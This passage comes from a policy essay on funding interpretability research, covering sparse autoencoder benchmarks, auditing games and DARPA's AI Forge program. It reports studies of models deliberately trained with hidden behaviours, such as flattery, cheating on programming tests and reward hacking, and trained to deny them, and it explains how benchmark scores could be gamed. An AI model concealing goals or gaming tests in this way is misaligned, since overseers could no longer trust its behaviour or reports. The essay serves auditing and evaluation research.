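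The objective has other limitations. An SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every possible activation vector by giving each one its own feature, which would explain nothing. And if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. The paper's conference version gives 7–9% for three of the four designs tested, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The exact figure probably depends on the artificial data and on what counts as recovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin,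 2026) used different artificial data and matched each SAE feature to a true one. For nearly all the SAEs, the average similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither result justifies a milestone based on reconstruction alone.

Researchers often report a more practical score called loss recovered. They replace the model's activations with the SAE's approximation and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. Suppose its cross-entropy is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when the activations are all zero, and is 2.4 with the SAE. The score is

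(2.4 − 10.0) ÷ (2.0 − 10.0) = 0.95

This is further from perfect than it sounds, because an increase of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct next word only about two-thirds of the probability it gave before (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67).

### Broader measures and their noise

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but came first on five of the eight measures over the usual range of sparsity. A program with a strict reconstruction milestone might have dropped the team that invented them. Dictionary size, the number of features in an SAE, would also be a poor milestone. When the researchers increased it from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and labels generally improved, but most designs got worse at separating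 different concepts.

Chanin, who had helped create SAEBench, later audited six of its tests, including one added after publication. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only random choices such as which features to sample. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level.

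| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a probe detect a concept from only five features? | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Can an AI model predict from a feature's label when it will be active? | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Can a user change one fact about a city without changing others? | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Does removing 10 features stop a classifier from using a misleading clue? | 0.174 | 0.031 |
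| Does removing 50 features damage one category and spare the rest? | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests had worse problems than noise. With 500 features removed, scores on both fell as the SAEs were trained longer. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on the misleading-clue test. Chanin recommends against using either test. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five measures, including these two, so the case for that design is weaker than it first appeared, though still stronger than reconstruction alone would suggest.

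Small improvements were hard to detect even with the other tests. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures showed a reliable difference between the versions, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. On several others, the best version changed with each starting point. If a manager used such a measure to choose between two similar teams, the result would often depend on chance.

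Label scores also need a control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs for models with random parameters often scored about as well on labels and reconstruction as SAEs for trained models. A milestone could require an SAE for a trained model to score higher than one for a randomized model. The manager would still have to decide how to weigh the tests against each other, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that any single combined score would rest on arbitrary choices.

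### SAEs against simpler methods

A more demanding test is whether an SAE helps someone do a job better than they could without it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the activation vector at the end of the text. One set of probes applied five standard kinds of classifier directly to this vector. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

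The researchers imitated a practitioner who tries several methods on practice data and keeps the best one. With plenty of training data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average score on new data. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when the data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled. One feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations of them.

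Their most useful finding for someone writing a milestone is that the choice of baseline can change the result. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that used the whole text beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, but the ordinary probes saw only the end of the text. When the researchers added a good ordinary probe that used the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. A team that supplied its own baseline could report the higher figure without meaning to mislead.

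Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They used 4,046 examples for training and tested the probes on 3,850 from other sources, with kinds of disguise that the probes hadn't seen. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds of request. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those on the original activations, so the SAE had apparently discarded relevant information.

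SAEs did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, which a probe could have exploited. The team thinks it could have found the problem in other ways, given more time. Similarly, an SAE feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect that many labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were wrong. They later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same errors.

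Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs break activations into the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data. Another participant in the discussion noted that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when someone already has clean, labeled examples. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that SAEs should at least have come close.

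The results are good evidence against funding a dictionary to improve classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether dictionaries can find behavior that nobody has labeled. The 113-task team's *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* also calls it reasonable to keep working on SAEs if someone has a promising direction. A milestone for dictionaries should therefore test them on a job for which labeled examples aren't available.

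Newer methods may do that job better. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would be transformative, but their harmful-requests experiment tested SAEs, so it is only indirect evidence. In the discussion that followed, one researcher praised cross-layer transcoders as a source of hypotheses, partly because their developers accepted that people would sometimes have to adjust the features by hand. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. They did better than SAEs in a 2026 auditing test, so a program that committed to SAEs in 2024 might have missed a better tool.

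### Features that change with the random seed

A product specification normally assumes that two competent teams would build roughly the same thing. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds, which set each SAE's initial parameters. They used two methods to pair each feature in one SAE with its best match in the other, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

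By this definition, the two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. The figure was 42% for smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many features that appeared in only one SAE still had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses many features that a person could understand.

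Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. Two dictionaries can divide that activity differently without either being wrong. A funder therefore couldn't use one dictionary to confirm that a model has no feature for deception.

A stability milestone would therefore be informative, but it could also give teams the wrong incentive. Features were more stable in smaller SAEs and in the older ReLU design, so a team could raise its score by choosing either, even though other designs beat ReLU on five of the eight measures in SAEBench.

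### Testbeds with known mechanisms

Testbeds are easier to specify because their builders know at least part of the answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods on four tasks, including arithmetic and grade-school science questions. In another, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The researchers want to know which parts of the model, together called a circuit, produce the answer.

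To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one with a different answer. They leave the circuit alone and give every other part the values it had for the altered sentence. If the circuit is right, the model should still prefer "Mary". With m for the strength of that preference, the score is

faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with no circuit) ÷ (m for the whole model − m with no circuit)

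If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with no circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts of the model that make its answer worse. Leaving them out might raise the preference to 5, for example, and the faithfulness to 1.25. That is good if the goal is to find the parts that help, but bad if the goal is to explain everything the model does. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using one word for both goals, so they created a separate measure for each. They test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that researchers can't make a method win by choosing a convenient size.

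The benchmark also has a private test set, which for the sentence above uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Its first results ranked the methods clearly. At finding where a model stores a particular variable, a method trained with labeled examples did best, and SAE features did no better than single neurons. A team that improved on these results would know more about where the model does a task. But the tasks are simple, and a method that can locate a name in a sentence won't necessarily find a hidden goal.

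### Auditing games

Auditing games test directly whether investigators can find a planted goal. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues planted the goal of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task well. Three of four teams found it. Marks later said that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good alternative to interpretability in that game. This weakens the result as evidence for interpretability tools. Another limitation is that a person can play each game only once.

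In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tests. They trained each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

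The investigator chatted with a model, used any extra tool it had, and made ten guesses. Another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations, far more than people could do. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded.

| Tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
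| Chat, plus a tool that lets the model continue plain text | About 35% |
| Same, with a second AI model writing many varied texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. On one version of a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with the best tools that didn't look inside the model. In another case, the SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, which were relevant to the cheating, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. As in DARPA's Explainable AI program, good evidence was of limited use to an investigator who didn't know how to follow it up.

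### Planted behavior and natural behavior

AuditBench's models are probably easier to investigate than ordinary ones because their makers trained each behavior deliberately, in a short period after the main training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activity. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely.

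The results also depended on how the behaviors were planted. Averaged over the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of behaviors in the easiest group of models, which had learned them from documents, but only 22.2% in the hardest, which had learned them from conversations and had stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that hides something, so a program that tested tools only on the easy group could approve ones that would fail on such a model.

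Researchers could make the tests more realistic by including side effects of training as well as behaviors chosen in advance. Some models, for example, develop broad misbehavior after training on a narrow task. But the more natural a behavior is, the less certain researchers can be about what a tool should find. AuditBench already has a version of TrojAI's problem with natural Trojans, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the original model's own quirks. A funder should treat success on planted behaviors as a minimum requirement, since a tool that can't find a planted goal is unlikely to find a subtler one.

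### Software

For plain-text continuation, better software around the same underlying method raised the success rate from about 35% to 58%. Without that software, the AI investigator never used the tool in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it. People may behave differently, but the experiment shows that outsiders can measure the benefit of well-designed software.

Correctness is even easier to specify. The model's output should stay the same when a program records activations without changing them, or when a user replaces an activation with itself. A funder could also require support for each major open-weight model within 30 days of its release, and pay an outside group to check. Karvonen and colleagues set similar requirements for SAEBench, including one script for every test and at most two hours per SAE.

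Software can meet such a specification and still calculate something useless, as SAEBench's misleading-clue test did. The specification should therefore cover what the software does for its users, and a separate study should test whether the software's measures are useful.

### An illustration: one goal, two plans

Suppose a funder has $20 million for open dictionaries for a recent open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. The model and the figures in both plans are invented. The ARPA-style version might look like this:

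| | Phase 1: months 1–12 | Phase 2: months 13–30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | Four, with different methods | The best two |
| Product | Dictionaries for three layers | Dictionaries for all 80 layers |
| Cost | $8 million for teams, $2 million for testing | Same |
| Concepts: accuracy of five-feature probes | 0.03 above a standard SAE | 0.05 above a standard SAE |
| Stability: features shared between two seeds | 50% | 60% |
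| Hidden behavior: investigator's success rate | 10 points above chat alone, on 20 models | 5 points above the best tools without a dictionary, on 60 models |

A team would continue to Phase 2 only if it met the hidden-behavior milestone and at least one of the others. If no team qualified, the program would end with half its money unspent.

The concept milestone is well above the 0.008 that Chanin found a single comparison could detect, though the test team would have to remeasure the noise on its own model. The stability milestone requires a large improvement on the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama. For hidden behavior, 20 models with 16 attempts each give 320 attempts. At a success rate near 35%, luck could produce a difference of about 7 points. The real margin is probably larger because attempts on the same model tend to have similar outcomes, so a cautious manager would use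 more models if the budget allowed.

An FRO with the same money might hire 16 people for three years: a director, four researchers, seven engineers, two evaluators, and two people to write documentation and help users. At $250,000 each per year, they would cost $12 million. Renting 64 processors continuously at $2.50 an hour each would cost another $4.2 million. That leaves $1.8 million for storage and labeling, and $2 million for maintenance after the FRO closes. Its schedule might be:

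| Month | Release or decision |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | Dictionaries for three layers, with the training code |
| 12 | Choice of method for the full set, or closure if outside testers find no benefit |
| 18 | Labeled dictionaries for 40 layers |
| 24 | All 80 layers, with second copies of eight from a different seed |
| 30 | The same product for a second model |
| 36 | Handover to a permanent maintainer |

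The ARPA-style plan tests four methods and makes further funding depend on their scores. The FRO plan delivers more to users and includes support, but it would probably have time to compare only one or two methods before month 12. By then the FRO would have spent about $6 million, compared with $10 million for Phase 1 of the ARPA-style plan, so stopping it early wouldn't necessarily cost more. But the decision to stop would be harder, because the people who know the results best would be deciding whether to close their own organization.

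### Meeting the numbers without understanding the model

Each of these numbers has a shortcut:

| Milestone | Shortcut | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept accuracy | Train the dictionary on labeled examples of the test concepts | Test concepts that the team has never seen |
| Shared features | Reduce the number of features, or start both copies from the same values | Fix the size and have the test team train the second copy |
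| Hidden behavior | Guess the behaviors that testers usually plant | Use new behaviors and allow fewer guesses |
| Release dates | Publish a poor dictionary on time | Have outsiders score it before release |

An investigator could beat the best real tool on AuditBench's hidden-behavior test without looking at the model. The benchmark's 14 behaviors are public and the investigator gets ten guesses, so naming ten behaviors from the list would be right 10/14, or 71%, of the time, compared with 58% for the best real tool. There is no sign that this happened in the original experiment, but later AI agents may have read the paper during training, so even a well-meaning team could get an inflated score.

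A team could also take the stability shortcut by accident. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in its original Gemma Scope release. The shared seed probably helped an outside group get an encouraging result when matching features between layers of the model.

A hidden test set prevents many of these shortcuts. In the example, the test team would keep the concepts and the hidden-behavior models on its own machines, as the evaluators did in IARPA's TrojAI program, and replace them between phases. The test set should also include some models with harmless extra training and no planted behavior. Every AuditBench model has something to find, so an investigator can make nine false accusations and one correct guess without penalty. On a harmless model, all ten guesses would count as errors.

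Keeping the test data secret doesn't fix a measure that rewards the wrong thing. The misleading-clue test would have given a perfect dictionary a poor score whether or not the teams had seen the data. Before Phase 1, the test team could use each measure to score a perfect dictionary for artificial data, a dictionary for a randomized model, and a good linear probe. If a measure didn't rank the perfect dictionary first, or couldn't distinguish a trained model's dictionary from the randomized one, the manager should remove it. These checks would take a small team a few months and could prevent a $20 million program from optimizing for the wrong measure.

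### Which products are ready

Interpretability software is ready for a build plan because a funder can describe what it should do and outsiders can test it. AuditBench also shows that better engineering can help an investigator even when the underlying method stays the same. The plan should leave room for new methods, because software built only for SAEs could become outdated.

Testbeds with planted behaviors can also be built to a plan. Sheshadri and colleagues have built 56 models and a way to make more, so the next team would need to add harmless models, new behaviors and more varied training, and keep a fresh set hidden. Testbeds for behavior that arises in ordinary training are better suited to competing approaches, since researchers don't yet know how to make one with a trustworthy answer.

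Dictionaries are also a case for funding competing methods. SAEs might still be useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but activation oracles or transcoders might do this better. A funder could pay for something like Phase 1 of the illustration and delay the full set until one method helped investigators find hidden behavior. A complete list of everything a model represents is not yet a suitable goal for either kind of plan, because no one can say what it would contain when two SAEs for the same model share only 30% of their features.

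## Proposals and first programs for interpretability

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended "a technology development program led by DARPA" to advance interpretability and two related fields. DARPA's *AI Forge* quotes this recommendation to explain the research areas of the program that followed. The plan named NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as DARPA's partners. CAISI is part of NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests.

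The Federation of American Scientists made a broader case in a 2025 memo, urging the government to fund interpretability research, work with AI companies on it, and favor interpretable systems in federal purchasing. The purchasing preference would help with a weakness of any ARPA-style program in this field by creating customers for the results.

There doesn't appear to be an equally prominent proposal for an interpretability FRO. The Action Plan's recommendation on FROs wasn't specific to interpretability, and most of Convergent Research's projects are in other fields. This may be because founders have trouble finding a donor, not because an FRO wouldn't work.

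### From a clause to a program

DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge on June 1, 2026, after holding a workshop that January with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The workshop report sets out 15 research challenges, five each in AI interpretability, AI control, and adversarial robustness. University teams propose one-year projects, called Project Ventures, to address them.

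DARPA argues that companies neglect national security needs because the work has no immediate commercial payoff. This resembles the incentive argument for shared tools, but a feature dictionary for a popular open-weight model isn't obviously a national security need, so a program designed to meet those needs might never fund one.

The program manager, Matthew Marge, gives another reason in DARPA's launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026). He says some projects need both companies, which have the computing power and the best models, and universities, which have the people for long, difficult research. This fits interpretability well, because universities can't easily run large models.

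AI Forge is small for its range of subjects. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* describes it as a $40 million initiative. First-cycle awards are capped at $1.5 million, so that budget would fund at most 26 full-size projects before administration and testing costs, an average of fewer than two for each of the original 15 challenges. DARPA's Explainable AI program probably spent a similar amount or more on explanation alone.

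### The five interpretability challenges

AI Forge defines interpretability more broadly than most researchers who train SAEs would, including the behavior and effects of AI systems as well as their internal computation. DARPA wants "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that people in particular jobs can use to anticipate failures and make decisions. The Explainable AI program set out with a similar goal in 2017, when AI systems were far less capable.

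The first challenge is to scale up causal interpretability. Suppose a model recommends which trucks to search at a checkpoint, and a researcher finds that a feature for mud is active whenever the model flags a truck. The model might flag trucks because of the mud, or for another reason that muddy trucks tend to share. She can test this by subtracting the feature and checking whether the recommendation changes. DARPA wants methods that can also predict what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions, such as a dust storm that makes every truck look muddy. It hopes researchers could use the same methods to extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data.

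The second challenge concerns failures that appear only after a long series of actions, and it asks for methods that work without access to the model's internals. Imagine that an AI agent managing supplies orders the wrong parts at step 90 because of something that happened much earlier. If the investigators can restore the agent and its surroundings to any earlier step, they can run it 20 times from there and count the failures. Suppose 15% of runs from step 10 fail, compared with 90% from step 60. The main cause probably lies between them. Testing all 90 steps would take 1,800 runs, but repeatedly halving the interval would take about

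log₂(90) × 20 ≈ 6.5 × 20 = 130 runs

The shortcut works only if the failure rate rises sharply at one point. DARPA also wants to explain gradual drift, which no single step causes, and to keep records that investigators can trust afterward.

The third challenge is to automate explanations for different users and for text, images, audio and other sensor data. A mechanic and an intelligence analyst might need different explanations of the same decision. DARPA recognizes that an automatic system could produce fluent but false explanations, so it requires continuous verification. A simple check would be to test how well a second AI model, given only the explanation, predicts the first model's next decisions. The check would need a model with random parameters as a control, as the label scores for SAEs do.

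The fourth challenge concerns agents. Researchers have usually asked why a model produced a particular word, but an agent's operator wants to know why it made a plan, used a tool, or changed what it stored in memory. DARPA suggests looking for behavioral "fingerprints" of common failures, or tracing strange behavior to the part of training that caused it. Testbeds like AuditBench could show whether an interpretability tool traced a hidden behavior to the right cause.

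The fifth challenge is to evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery, even when they know more than the experts judging them. If a system proposes a new battery material, for example, it should also supply evidence that lets others find errors and repeat the work. Such evaluation is worth funding, but it mainly checks whether a result is correct. An evaluator could repeat every simulation and confirm the material's properties without learning anything about how the model came up with the material.

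Only the first of these challenges clearly requires researchers to study a model's internals. The third and fourth could involve such work, but a team could also address them by analyzing the model's behavior. The program's title might therefore lead interpretability researchers to expect more money for mechanistic work than the program will provide.

### Missing tools

DARPA does not ask for an open dictionary, a maintained software library, or a public set of models with hidden behaviors in any of the five challenges. This is surprising because it plans to judge the program partly by whether it creates "shared tools, common standards, and credible, verifiable benchmarks". A team could still propose a tool as part of its research, such as matching dictionaries for two families of models to test whether the same causal explanations apply to both. But the reviewers would judge the dictionaries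 by how well they helped answer that question, and nobody would have money to maintain them after the project.

Leaving out dictionaries is defensible, because DARPA wants to complement the companies' work, and Google and Alibaba already publish dictionaries for models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Leaving out testbeds is harder to justify, since every team needs some way to tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible. If each team chooses its own test, the results will be as hard to compare as those from the first phase of Explainable AI.

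The program's design may include a remedy. Marge's slides, *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), list "scalable T&E infrastructure" (test and evaluation) among AI Forge's components but don't describe what it will contain. IARPA, one of the program's sponsors, ran TrojAI. A common server with hidden models, built on that experience, could be AI Forge's most useful contribution to interpretability. It would also let the program compare teams that worked on different challenges.

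Access to models is also uncertain. DARPA promises university researchers frontier-scale computing and models, and the instructions for applicants mention model credits. Ordinary credits for a commercial model don't include access to its activations. Unless the companies offer more, a team working on the first challenge would probably have to use open-weight models. The second challenge doesn't require internal access, so it would be easier to pursue on a closed model.

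### Getting a project funded

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition, and the company GovSignals runs its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the process for applicants:

1. Riverside posts a call to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum.
2. Each university submits one abstract of up to five pages, addressing a single challenge.
3. Riverside sends the abstracts to a governing council, which chooses teams for Pitch Day.
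4. After the presentations, the council chooses the winners.
5. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

The application is short, as in most ARPA-style programs, although each team must also send supporting forms, an estimate of its resources, and a letter from the university. The limit of one abstract per institution keeps the council's work manageable. GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions in August 2026, so if all applied, the council would have at most 645 pages of abstracts to read.

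The limit also forces a university with strong interpretability and robustness groups to choose between them, so the council never sees the other group's proposal. If several abstracts arrive from one university, only the first that meets the requirements counts. Researchers can join another university's team without using up their own university's place, which partly solves the problem. But a funder that wanted competing approaches to one difficult question might still get fewer than the field could offer.

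Only US universities and military academies can apply, so nonprofits that build interpretability tools, such as Transluce and EleutherAI, can't lead a project. They, like an FRO, could take part only if a university brought them in as partners with Riverside's approval. Northeastern University, which runs the NDIF service for experiments on large models, is on the list of participating institutions. It could propose extending NDIF, but that would use the only abstract it can submit for the cycle.

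Each project has one principal investigator, who must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their working time on it, or about two and a half months of full-time work over 12 months. Students, postdoctoral researchers and staff would do most of the rest. Foreign researchers can take part but need approval before the pitch stage, which will be an added burden for AI research groups that employ many of them.

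DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request for information, described projects of "$750K to $3M or higher" lasting up to a year, but the first cycle capped them at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. Computing is budgeted separately and has no fixed limit. Applicants estimate how much cloud computing or model credit they need and justify the amount. This considerably helps teams that want to train SAEs on a large model.

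GovSignals also tells teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, preferably Apache 2.0. They must disclose any earlier intellectual property the project relies on. This requirement is sensible for research tools, because a public dictionary would be of limited use if people needed a private program to run it.

### The first two cycles

Cycle 1 had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the program then had no active projects. No awards appear to have been announced by late November, nearly six months after the launch. By then the council may have chosen teams that were still negotiating their contracts. In its June request, DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed such a subcontract within 30 days of selection, so it evidently expected that paperwork might cause delays.

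DARPA received nearly 130 responses to that request and describes them as proof of urgent national demand. The responses show that universities want to take part, but a university has good reason to fill in a form of up to eight pages for a chance at future funding, whether or not any military user wants the research. An agency's commitment of staff to test a particular tool would be better evidence of demand.

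The challenges had already changed by November. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists two interpretability challenges for Cycle 2 instead of five, and adds AI Assurance as a fourth research area. It also gives CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The nearest matches between the two lists, judging by their headings, are:

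| Cycle 1 interpretability challenge | Nearest heading in Cycle 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Causal interpretability | Establish Causal Accountability |
| Black-box analysis of long failures | Predict Emerging Failure; Establish Causal Accountability |
| Automated interpretability | None |
| Interpretability of agents | None within interpretability |
| Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Verify Scientific Outputs, now under AI Assurance |

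Some of the missing subjects may still be eligible under the new headings. For example, a team could use automated explanations to predict a failure. But the emphasis has shifted toward detecting failures and finding their causes. Moving scientific evaluation to AI Assurance makes the interpretability area more coherent, though shared tools don't appear in the two remaining headings either.

### How far AI Forge follows the ARPA model

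AI Forge has a DARPA program manager, a practical mission, and challenges that the funder chose before it asked for proposals. In those respects it looks like an ARPA-style program. The comparison with CLARA, the small DARPA program on AI and logical reasoning, shows how much else is different:

| | CLARA | AI Forge, first cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Targets on six measures | A broad question for each challenge |
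| Length | 24 months, in two phases | 12 months |
| Maximum award | $2 million, or about $83,000 a month | $1.5 million, or $125,000 a month, with computing extra |
| Decision to continue | After month 15 | None announced within a project |
| Evaluation | Separate test team | Demonstration to the council, with shared testing planned |
| Combining the teams' work | One team builds a common library | No common product announced |

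The last difference is probably the most important. An ARPA-style manager usually wants the teams' results to fit together, but AI Forge's projects could all succeed without their results combining into anything larger. One team might explain an agent's plans while another traced the causes of a vision model's mistakes, and neither would need the other's work. This makes AI Forge more like a series of competitive research grants with a DARPA manager and close government attention.

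The governing council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-leader, also has much of a program manager's usual power. In Marge's slides, it is responsible for approving projects, alongside advisory boards for AI companies and for national security users. A council can know more than a single manager, and it may be less likely to fund only its favorite school of interpretability. But if its members vote for projects that nobody dislikes, it will be less willing than ARPA-E's managers to fund proposals that divide reviewers.

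Nobody outside the program can tell which of these will happen, because AI Forge hasn't published how the council reaches its decisions. The council could record each member's scores before the discussion and keep them, including those for rejected teams. Researchers could then check whether projects that divided the council did better or worse than the ones everyone liked, and follow the teams that narrowly missed selection.

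Involving companies helps because they know which problems they are already working on, can provide models, and can adopt the results. But they helped choose the challenges, and none of the five calls for letting outsiders examine their models' internals. This doesn't show that the companies kept such a challenge off the list, because defense agencies often have to test software without seeing inside it and so have their own reasons to want black-box methods. Still, a program that depends on companies for computing is badly placed to demand access that they don't want to give.

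The program has better prospects for transition than TrojAI had. Its sponsors include the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose JATIC program pays for work on the toolkit that came out of Explainable AI. The program's hypothesis, as NSF and DARPA both state it, is that "pre-competitive" research, meaning work that rival companies can all use, will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. NSF and DARPA could test part of this by counting how many sponsors still use a project's software two years after its demonstration.

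AI Forge might still develop into something closer to the ARPA model. The council could use the repeated calls as go/no-go decisions, funding the best first-year teams again and dropping the rest. This would work only if the teams knew beforehand what results would earn a second award, and if the challenges stayed the same long enough for those criteria to apply. The second cycle has a new list of challenges, which makes the second condition doubtful.

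### Grants, a prize and ARIA

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, instead funds interpretability through research grants. Grants give researchers more freedom to follow an unexpected result, but they don't by themselves solve the maintenance problem.

Martian, an AI startup, has offered a $1 million prize for interpretability research. With a prize, competitors carry the risk of failure instead of the funder, and anyone can enter, including people whom a grant panel would never have chosen. If 40 teams with equal chances each spend $50,000 of their own time and computing, they spend $2 million in total for a $1 million prize, so each can expect to get back only half its costs. Teams that wanted to do the work anyway would enter, but few would hire engineers for it. A prize would therefore suit a new method that someone can test on a hidden model, but it would be a poor way to fund several years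 of software support.

The UK agency ARIA has taken an approach closer to DARPA's with Safeguarded AI. The program aims to make AI systems safer by checking their actions against a mathematical model of the world and proving that they stay within agreed limits. It has more in common with CLARA than with SAE research because it would provide assurance without fully explaining the AI's internal computation. ARIA has revised the program since it started. The freedom to revise a program is useful when AI is changing quickly, but a team can lose support for work in the original plan.

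### One year or several

AI Forge's projects are deliberately short. Marge contrasts its "fast-paced, 6-month venture cycles" with rigid government purchasing that takes years, and he emphasizes in his slides how often companies now release new models. The six months is the interval between calls, and each project lasts twelve months. DARPA also plans to revise the challenges every six months. The concern about how quickly models change is reasonable, since a five-year program on the models of 2021 would have missed most of what interpretability researchers now study.

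How much it matters depends on what a team is building. Suppose a question about one particular model has a 5% chance each month of no longer being worth answering. The chance that it still matters is

0.95¹² ≈ 54% after one year

0.95³⁶ ≈ 16% after three years

If software for recording activations in many models had only a 1% chance per month of becoming obsolete, it would have about a 70% chance of still being useful after three years (0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70). These rates are invented, but they show why the same funder could sensibly fund work on a question about a current model for one year and a software library for three.

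Short projects also spend a larger share of their time getting started. If a team needs three months to hire people, arrange computing and learn the software, it loses a quarter of a one-year project but only a twelfth of a three-year one. AI Forge reduces this problem by funding universities, which already employ students and researchers. But experienced software engineers, the people most needed to build shared tools, might not leave permanent jobs for a 12-month contract.

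Experience with existing tools mostly supports longer funding terms for infrastructure. NDIF has a four-year agreement with NSF. TrojAI's first rounds revealed that its scoring method was flawed, and its most informative tests came later. Lean had ten years of development before its FRO began. A one-year project might still produce a good tool. Google DeepMind released the second Gemma Scope only 16 months after the first, but it already had the staff and the computing system, and didn't need to win a new competition in between.

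A successful team can apply to AI Forge again, but it might not be selected, and its engineer could find another job while it waits. With calls every six months, a second group of projects would start when the first was only halfway through, and the council couldn't see the first group's final results until about the time of the third call. A team that had finished a promising tool would then need the current challenges to still cover it, and its university to choose it over every other AI group on campus.

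The Lean FRO plans six months at a time but keeps its engineers when the plans change, so users still have someone to contact. AI Forge could adopt this compromise for the small part of its work that produces shared tools. Four engineers, at the $250,000 each assumed earlier, would cost $1 million a year, or 2.5% of the program's reported budget. They could run the common tests and maintain the best software from finished projects, while the research teams continued to change every year.
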